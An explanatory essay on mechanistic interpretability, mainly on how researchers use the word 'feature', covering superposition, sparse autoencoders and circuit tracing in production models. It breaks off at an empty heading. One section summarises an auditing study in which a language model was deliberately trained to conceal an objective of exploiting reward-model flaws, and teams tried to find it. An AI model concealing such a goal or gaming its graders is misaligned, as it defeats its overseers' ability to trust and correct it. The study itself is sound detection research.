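# Interpretability Progress Without an Agreed Definition of a Feature

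## What researchers mean by a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers and connections inside it. People write the procedure that trains a network, but the training sets the network's parameters, often many billions of them, and nobody knows beforehand what those parameters will compute. Researchers describe what they find in terms of "features". A feature is roughly a basic unit of what a network represents or computes, though researchers disagree about any more exact definition. For example, a network might have one feature for curved lines in a picture and another for text in French.

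Researchers openly admit that they have no agreed definition of a feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) laid out much of the field's later programme in their essay *Zoom In*, but conceded that there was no consensus on what the objects of study were. They quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field still lacked a theoretical framework for formally defining features. Another researcher writes in *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that people in the field "simply can’t agree on what ‘features’ are".

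Since 2020, researchers have built tools for extracting features, used them to publish maps of large models, and changed course several times, all without an agreed definition of a feature. Some think it was right to do this work before settling on a definition. Others think the lack of one did real damage, or that the field can manage without the concept. How much this disagreement matters depends on how much the candidate definitions differ, and comparing them requires some technical background.

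### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Hidden units of this kind are called neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each input, which together form a vector, a point in a 1,000-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

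Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token. Attention heads add information from other tokens to that vector. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks process each token separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of hidden units, apply a nonlinearity to each unit, multiply by a second matrix to return to the original size, and add the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units in the MLP blocks.

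A direction in the space of activations is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another. To measure how strongly an activation vector points along it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the products. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. A famous example of a meaningful direction comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", so gender and royalty each seem to have a direction in that space.

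The neuron axes are special among these directions in some layers but not others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a short argument. If we apply an arbitrary invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that read it, the model behaves exactly as before, but every axis now represents something different, so the old axes can't have been special. The same argument applies to the residual stream. It fails for the hidden layer of an MLP block, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and a change of axes would alter the result. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes of such a layer a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

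### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. For example, one neuron in an image classifier fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be the exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition to the usual definition of a polysemantic neuron, requiring that changing the neuron's activation also influence the model's behaviour on both of the unrelated concepts.

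Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Olah and colleagues came to it through an observation about InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no car neuron, and the car signal is spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them, and the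 network needs one fewer neuron.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere with one another, so when one is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. The interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

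Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to check by hand. They invented the features themselves. Each was a number that took the value zero with probability S and otherwise fell somewhere between 0 and 1, and each had a weight for how much it mattered to the training loss. The network had to squeeze a list x of these numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

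x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction assigned to feature i, and b is a bias, a constant that the network adds before the ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

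A single opposite pair shows why this works. Two features share one axis but point in opposite directions, so the stored number is x₁ − x₂. Applying a ReLU to it returns x₁ exactly whenever x₂ is zero, and applying a ReLU to its negative returns x₂ exactly whenever x₁ is zero. Errors occur only when both features are present, which happens in 1% of inputs if each feature is independently present in 10%. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 shows up at strength 0.31 in each of its neighbours. A small negative bias before the ReLU removes this false signal but also shrinks the true values, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, explains.

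The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but it is weaker evidence about language models, where researchers neither chose the features nor have a list of them. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In the simplest case, two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neuron axes, so both neurons respond to both features even though there are as many neurons as features. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. It measures the number of features that one can read back per dimension, for a given type of decoder, distribution of feature values and tolerance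 for error. This measure still assumes that one knows what to count as a feature.

Superposition rests on a more general assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts, decomposability and linearity. Decomposability means that an activation vector breaks up into features whose meanings don't depend on each other's values. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction, so the vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They expected linearity because most of the arithmetic in a network is already linear, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

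The hypothesis has a strong version, that all concepts work this way, and a weak version, that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple classifiers can often detect a concept along a single direction, and adding a direction to the activations can change behaviour in the expected way. They consider the strong version contradicted by several examples, including quantities that a network appears to represent along a curve. But the strength of these counterexamples depends on how one defines a feature. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

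### The rival definitions

Even the founding essay, *Zoom In*, used "feature" both for what researchers start with and for what they hope to extract from it. It opened with the claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, but its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that turns an input into one number. By that definition the cat-and-car neuron is a feature, though a polysemantic one, and the glossary has separate entries for "meaningful" and "pure" features. Under the opening claim, the neuron seems more like an obstacle to finding features, and Olah and colleagues hope to "unfold" such neurons into pure ones.

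Two years later, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the problem and considered three definitions. They thought "any function of the input" was too broad, because it doesn't distinguish cat and car, which seem to be features, from cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car, which seem to be mixtures of features. They thought "a property that humans understand" was too narrow, because AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has thought of yet. They provisionally defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models.

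Elhage and colleagues called their definition of a feature slightly circular and said they weren't much attached to it. They thought it was probably important not to commit to a definition too soon, and cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research forces people to rethink their definitions.

The circularity bothered some readers. In a web forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, one objected that the definition just replaces one question with another, since one now has to ask what a large enough network dedicates neurons to. The question got no answers. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) raises the more practical objection that nobody knows when a network is "sufficiently large". To find out whether a direction in a present-day model is a feature, one would have to train a much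 bigger model, inspect its neurons and match them up with the direction. The answer might also keep changing as networks grow. A bigger network might have a neuron for dogs, a still bigger one might add neurons for each breed, and it isn't obvious where this stops.

The same paper discusses feature dimensionality, a measure that Elhage and colleagues introduced. It equals 1 if a feature has a dimension to itself and falls towards 0 if the feature shares its space with many others or if the network never learned it. The measure works for toy models, but in other models researchers generally don't know the relevant features, so they have nothing to check the numbers against.

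Most published work takes some object that a researcher can point to and calls that a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges interpretability researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference, list four such objects:

- a single neuron
- a linear direction
- a dictionary element of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time
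- a node in a circuit, meaning a part of the network that together with other parts produces some behaviour

They describe the SAE usage as the dominant one at present, and they attribute the variety of usages to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". Their own definition is different again. A feature is any subspace of the space of activations (or of some transformed version of it), and whether it means anything is a separate question that needs separate evidence. This definition ends arguments about whether something "really is" a feature, but any layer with more than one dimension has infinitely many subspaces, so being a feature implies little.

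Researchers who have to define a feature on the spot tend to give an ambitious definition, in which features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the variables it operates on. They compare finding features to decompiling software, where an engineer works back from machine code to the variables of the original program. Most people in the field would probably like this definition to be right. But a trained network, unlike compiled software, may have no single clean algorithm behind it.

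The primitives are hard to identify even in very small networks. Researchers have closely studied a network that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face), and they changed their account of its MLP block twice. They first established, by trying every possible input, that the block in effect multiplies sines and cosines together, but they didn't know how. A later guess was that it approximates (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 with straight-line pieces and takes the difference, which equals xy. Closer analysis then showed that it approximates a trigonometric integral. Since three accounts of one block in a toy network each seemed reasonable for a while, the primitives of a language model are likely to be even harder to identify.

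Computational primitives also needn't be things that people would recognise. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes this point about the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network could compute entirely with variables in superposition, as the hypothesis claims, while many of those variables match no concept that anyone finds interpretable. Features defined as computational primitives would then differ from features defined as understandable properties, and a method that found one kind could miss the other.

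In day-to-day work, researchers usually mean something more modest by a feature. They mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents in a way that lets a researcher turn it up or down and see behaviour change sensibly. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept and whose activation both predicts the concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. They are explicitly agnostic about the structure's mathematical form, so it may be a direction or a curved surface.

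The openness is deliberate, and probably necessary for a survey that has to cover everybody's work. The survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, but later uses "feature" for any representation of a *human-interpretable* concept. It is therefore unclear whether a unit that is useful only to the network can be a feature, which was the AlphaFold problem from 2022. The survey also warns that one concept may have several features. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures may affect refusal just as much.

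Showing that a feature predicts behavior also takes different evidence from showing that it affects behavior, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with the same case. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. That result still doesn't identify *the* refusal mechanism or guarantee the same effect on a new kind of prompt. Two papers can therefore both report a refusal feature but have established quite different things.

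### Counting the features of a small network

The definition researchers choose can change how many features they count in a layer of a network. Suppose they have examined a network on twenty pictures of objects, which it sorts into four kinds: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One of its layers has a direction for colour and another for shape, and the next layer uses both to pick the name.

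The natural answer is two features, colour and shape, because these are the variables that the network's algorithm uses. One can imagine setting the weights by hand to make this true.

But one could also count four features, one for each kind of object. Let colour be −1 for blue and +1 for red, and let shape be −1 for an egg and +1 for a cube. The four kinds of object then sit at the corners of a square, each in its own direction from the centre. This description accounts for what the network does just as well. Software testers do something similar when they divide possible inputs into classes that should behave alike and then test each class. If the network's internals are similar within each class and clearly different between classes, someone checking whether the network is easy to fool has only four cases to examine.

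One could also count twenty features, one for each picture. If those twenty pictures were the only possible inputs, a list of what the network does on each would describe it completely and correctly. This may even be the right level of description for some of the information in language models. No rule connects celebrities to their birthdays, so a network that can give the dates has presumably memorised them one by one.

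The table sets the definitions side by side on this one layer.

| Definition of a feature | What counts in the example |
| --- | --- |
| A variable in the network's own algorithm | Two: colour and shape |
| Any function of the input | Over a million yes-or-no functions on the twenty pictures alone |
| A property that humans understand | Colour, shape and each of the four kinds, at the least |
| What a large enough network would give a neuron to | Nobody knows |
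| A linear direction | Infinitely many |
| A property one can manipulate to change behaviour | Colour and shape pass the test, and so do the four kinds |
| An SAE latent | Two, four or twenty, depending on the size of the SAE |

The manipulation test doesn't decide between the two kinds of feature, even though it involves changing the network's activations. Pushing the activations for a blue egg along the colour direction changes the answer to "red egg", and pushing them to the corner for red cubes changes it to "red cube". Both changes are sensible, so both kinds of feature pass.

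This ambiguity also affects other claims about the network, such as whether it has superposition. Under the criterion of Elhage and colleagues, a linear representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. The network's two-dimensional representation is not in superposition if its two features are colour and shape, but the same representation is in superposition if its features are the four kinds of object. These four form two pairs of opposite directions, the same arrangement that the toy network learned for four features at 80% sparsity.

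The two descriptions differ on new inputs. The description in terms of colour and shape can easily place a purple egg halfway along the colour axis, but the description in terms of four kinds has no place for it. A researcher with the wrong set of features can therefore describe every picture so far correctly and still be wrong about a new one.

### How a sparse autoencoder picks its features

Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways of dealing with superposition, which could be combined. One was to train models that don't have it. The other was to take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions it uses, allowing for more directions than dimensions. Much of the field's effort after 2022 went into the second, and the standard tool was the SAE. The underlying mathematics comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists were already using in the 1990s to break natural images down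 into sums of a few elements from a large set. The older methods usually ran a new search for the right elements on every input, which is too slow for a language model. In an SAE, a small network learns to estimate them in a single step.

Training starts with a large body of text. Researchers run the language model on it and record the activation vector at one chosen place, such as the output of an MLP block or the residual stream after some layer. Call this vector a, and say it has d numbers in it. The basic design, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies a by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

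s = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

The result s is a list of m numbers, where m is larger than d and often many times larger. Each of the m entries is the activation of one latent, the SAE's name for a learned unit. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, a latent can be completely off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

â = W_dec s + b_dec

Each latent corresponds to one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the language model's activation space. The reconstruction â is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector. An SAE can only reconstruct vectors in this form, so the hypothesis that activations are sums of feature directions is built into its design.

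Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + α‖s‖₁

Here ‖a − â‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, none of which can be negative. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but a tiny change in the weights almost never alters that number, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights during training. The sum is a workable substitute, but an SAE could lower it without switching any latents off, by making all its activations tiny and its directions correspondingly long. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers typically prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

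The weight α controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. With a high α, few latents are active on any input, which makes the result easier to read, but the reconstruction loses information. A low α has the opposite effect. At α = 0, training the SAE would be pointless, since an SAE with more latents than dimensions could learn to copy its input.

The penalty also makes SAEs of this type systematically underestimate how active their latents should be, because it grows with the size of each activation. Later designs try to avoid this. The TopK SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input, so the researcher chooses K instead of α.

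The other big choice is m, the number of directions in the full set, which researchers call the dictionary. It limits how many features the SAE can find. Before SAEs for language models existed, Elhage and colleagues listed having to choose this number as a drawback of searching for directions after a model is trained. In a model without superposition, one could count features by counting neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

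The eggs and cubes illustrate the effect of this choice. Suppose α is small, so that accurate reconstruction comes first. With only two latents, the way to reconstruct all four corners of the square exactly with the lowest penalty is to have one latent for colour and one for shape. With four latents, the SAE could have one each for red, blue, egg and cube. Each object would then activate two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2α. The SAE could instead have one latent for each kind of object, pointing from the centre of the square to that kind's corner. Each object would then activate one latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with one latent per kind. An SAE with four latents that minimises its loss will therefore have latents for combinations such as red cube and blue egg, even though the network is assumed to compute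 with colour and shape.

A larger dictionary again changes what counts as a feature. Real pictures of red cubes would differ a little, perhaps with one cube furry and another slightly translucent, so their activation vectors would scatter around the corner. Four latents leave those differences as reconstruction error. Twenty latents, one for each picture, could remove the error while keeping only one latent active at a time, provided the layer has enough dimensions for the encoder to separate the pictures.

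Researchers can train an SAE without saying what a feature is, because the loss function implicitly defines one as whatever a sparse sum of directions picks out, given the α and m they chose. A computer can apply this definition to billions of activation vectors, unlike the definition "what a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to". But the SAE definition doesn't refer to the network's algorithm, human understanding, or the effects of interventions. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE's features are not unique even when the reconstruction is perfect and the level of sparsity is fixed, so two SAEs can meet the definition equally well and find different features.

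## The case for going ahead without a definition

Researchers who defend going ahead can point to the SAE. In 2022 the field had no agreed definition of a feature. It then adopted SAEs, which didn't need one, and by 2025 laboratories had used them and related tools to study the internals of commercial language models. Some defenders expect experiments to supply the missing definition in time, while others deny that the field will ever need a single one.

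### Starting with a rough notion

The first version of the argument is that researchers can start with a working notion of a feature and refine it as evidence comes in. Elhage and colleagues reasoned this way when they declined to commit to a definition. The worry is that a definition written before the evidence would make its writers' existing beliefs harder to revise.

Work on the board game Othello shows how assuming the form of features in advance can go wrong. Li and colleagues looked for the state of the board in the activations of a transformer trained on Othello moves. They assumed that its features would be of the form "black has a piece here", and the network didn't seem to represent the board along directions. Nanda and colleagues then found the directions by looking instead for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton,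 Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that using dictionary learning (the family of methods to which SAEs belong) would have avoided this assumption. But avoiding a wrong assumption doesn't guarantee finding the right features. Robert Aizi applied SAEs to such a network in a 2024 report, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites, and found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

An early SAE project at the AI company Anthropic is a better example of evidence sharpening a concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had also tried the other route that Elhage and colleagues proposed, training models without superposition. They made activations so sparse that superposition became impossible, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

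A toy example shows how training can produce a neuron with two meanings. Suppose a network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and the data contain four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. This result helped to separate polysemanticity from superposition at a time, in 2022, when it was natural to treat polysemantic neurons as a symptom of superposition. It didn't require a definition of a feature, because the features in a toy example can be stipulated.

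The same project changed how its researchers understood superposition. They found clumps of similar directions where they had expected single directions spread out roughly evenly, as in the toy models. They began to suspect that some features have more than one dimension, and suggested that asking for the correct number of features may not be a well-posed question.

### Different units for different purposes

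The second version of the defence is pluralist. Training a network rewards any computation that lowers the loss, whichever features it uses, so there may be no privileged list of features for researchers to discover. If there isn't, what counts as a unit should depend on the researchers' goals.

Predicting how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs requires knowing the network's own variables, if it has any. For testing whether it behaves well on familiar inputs, it may be more useful to sort them into cases, like the four kinds of egg and cube, even if the network never represents those kinds. For facts the network has memorised, the right unit may be the individual fact. Pluralists ask only that people say which of these they mean by "feature", since many disputes seem to arise from two people using the word differently.

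Critics reply that an explanation built from the wrong units will fail on new inputs, because the network's behaviour depends on different variables. Pluralists can grant this and still sort inputs into cases, as software testers and mathematicians do without claiming that their cases are fundamental. As in a proof by cases, the cases must cover every input, and the claim must hold throughout each case. The conclusion doesn't follow if a tenth of the inputs fall outside every case, or if one case contains two kinds of behaviour that nobody has noticed. Researchers can check both conditions without agreeing on what a feature is, so they are a fair standard for a pluralist's use of SAEs.

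### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody knew how to interpret. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP and trained SAEs of many sizes on them, from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents.

Towards Monosemanticity tested whether latents were easier to understand than neurons. One author scored examples without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.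 This covered only 162 latents and neurons, so the authors also had the language model Claude write an explanation of each unit and then use it to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

They also examined a few latents closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% for strong activations and falls to 25% for the weakest. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model more likely to write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron served the same function. They acknowledged hand-picking these latents because they are easy to test (a computer can recognise Arabic characters, for example).

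The causal tests are the strongest part of the study. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them later, so when a latent that fires on Arabic script also promotes Arabic script, that agreement is new information about the model. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting network. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This result helps rule out the possibility that the original latents merely reflect patterns in the text.

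These results don't depend on a definition of a feature. They show that certain directions, which can be found automatically, are easier to interpret than neurons and have effects that match their interpretations. Bricken and colleagues called themselves agnostic about the much stronger claim that these directions are the units the model is built from. Their best evidence for it came from a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start. The typical latent had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So the latents aren't accidents of one training run, but they could still be a product of the data and the SAE's sparsity penalty, which both runs shared.

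The latents for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, show both the appeal of the method and the problem with it. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This split made sense because the software that splits text into tokens would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the model can infer from a lone digit that no digit comes next. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a feature that probably no one would have predicted.

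It is still unclear whether the model has one base64 feature or three. Bricken and colleagues found throughout their dictionaries that one feature in a smaller dictionary could become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features and that smaller ones summarize it more coarsely. If so, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it might seem. They also considered that the sparsity penalty might be pushing the SAE to represent "the in physics" as one feature when the model represents "the" and physics separately. They thought at least part of the splitting was real, because a model with a dedicated unit for the combination can make sharper predictions than one that adds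 up two general tendencies. Pluralists can use either description, but anyone who wants to know which features the model contains has to choose between them.

For a pluralist, coverage matters more. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the MLP's benefit. With 131,072 latents, it kept as much as 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into these percentages, since the remainder may consist of a great many rare features.

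### Production models

A one-layer model is far smaller than a commercial one, and in 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs would work at scale. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

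Many of the latents were much more abstract than those of the small model. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. Another fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other bugs. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model output a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A third latent fired on functions that add. When the researchers turned it up, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

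These experiments establish that the directions have specific and surprising effects. They are weaker evidence about what the directions do in normal use, because the interventions were so large. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge's latent was set to ten times the highest value seen in the data. A direction with a clear effect at that strength might have a minor effect, or a somewhat different one, at ordinary strengths.

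Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude could list them all. Concepts that came up more often in the training text were much more likely to have their own latent. As a rule of thumb, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with around a billion working latents. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that extracting everything with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

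It may be wrong to call the other boroughs missing, though. Templeton and colleagues noted that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. Without a definition, there is no clear way to decide whether New York City is a feature the SAE failed to find or a combination of two it found, and so no clear way to say how complete the dictionary is. Templeton and colleagues said they didn't know how they would recognise a complete set, "if that's even the right frame!" This uncertainty is awkward for the provisional view, since completeness is one of the things further experiments should improve.

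OpenAI published its own dictionary the following month. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. Only 7% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE.

They also measured how much the SAE had lost. A common method is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and compare the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. By that measure their SAE scored 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. So they also estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction in place. It was about 10% of the compute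 used to pretrain GPT-4. Neither figure depends on what a feature is, but the second should worry a pluralist who needs the cases to cover everything.

Gao and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the latents, which was difficult without a definition of a feature. One test checked how well any single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. Scores generally improved with larger dictionaries. But an SAE does well on this test by finding the features the test's designers expected, and Gao and colleagues conceded that it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural." They couldn't rely on the training objective either, because an infinitely large SAE that uses one latent at a time could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a latent for each, and we would learn nothing from it.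 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described the same difficulty. They could study in detail how to lower an SAE's loss, but not whether a lower loss got them closer to what they wanted.

### From latents to circuits

A list of latents doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Templeton and colleagues began to study this by switching off latents one at a time and seeing how the model's prediction of the next word changed. In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the text ends with "John feels". The two latents that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The most active latents were less useful, and included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Another prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and latents for Los Angeles and California were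 active as the model worked out the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took this much further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a variant of the SAE called a transcoder, which is trained to compute the MLP blocks' output from their input using a few active latents, rather than to reconstruct a single set of activations. The researchers could then draw a graph for a single prompt, showing which latents contributed to which others and to the answer.

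For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents, the model's output changed to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line with a different ending.

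The interventions took place in the original model, so their results hold whatever latents are. Something in the model works as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and researchers can swap it for another. The rhyming result shows that the model prepares the end of a line in advance, which is not obvious for a system that writes one token at a time. The graphs are meant to show more than this, but they describe how the transcoder computes the answer, and they describe how Claude computes it only to the extent that the latents correspond to variables Claude uses. The researchers also grouped related latents by hand to make the graphs readable, so the "Texas" in the diagram is partly their own construction. A pluralist would accept that. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

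### The hidden objective

All the results so far leave room for doubt about what counts as success. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to pursue a concealed aim for others to find. The aim was to do whatever the model believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are automated graders that score a language model's answers during training, and they have flaws that a model can exploit. Four teams who did not know about the aim then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

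Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

This is probably the best evidence for the pluralist view. The teams had to find a planted objective, and the people who had planted it could check their answers. An SAE can serve as an index in such a search. An auditor sees which latents are active when the model does something odd, looks up other texts that activate them, and gets an idea of what to investigate next. A latent that mixes several things, or captures only part of one, can still provide a useful lead, which the auditor can confirm by other means. The exercise doesn't show that the model has a single internal variable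 for its objective. It also doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, since the successful teams had several tools. Later comparisons with simpler methods were less favorable to SAEs.

### Why the work moved so fast

Only eight months separated the one-layer model from the GPT-4 dictionary, partly because the SAE turned a conceptual problem into an engineering one. Once researchers had accepted the loss as a stand-in for what they wanted, they could work on lowering it, which is what machine-learning laboratories are best at. Templeton and colleagues, for example, measured how the loss fell as they added computing power and used the trend to choose the settings for their largest runs. Bricken and colleagues had expected much of the agenda to depend on scaling, and saw this as a consolation because the leading companies have a lot of expertise in it.

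Small SAEs also take little compute to train, and one training run yields thousands or millions of latents to look at. Older methods could require a new set of examples for every concept. SAEs for the largest models need much more compute. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with a hundred latents per neuron, for an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. But people outside the big companies could do useful work on small open models.

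Shared tools made this even easier. Bricken and colleagues invited Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, to comment on their work, and his summary appeared alongside the original paper. He replicated their core results on another one-layer model and released two trained SAEs with a tutorial. Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of SAEs for the small model GPT-2, and a viewer for browsing latents. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone inspect ready-made SAEs for open models and use them to steer those models.

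A chatbot that calls itself a bridge is memorable and easy to understand, and it suggests that researchers have found the right latent to adjust. Such demonstrations were much more exciting than a definition would have been. This probably helped draw people into the field, but it also meant that the best-known latents were the ones that behaved most predictably.

### Coffee and coffins

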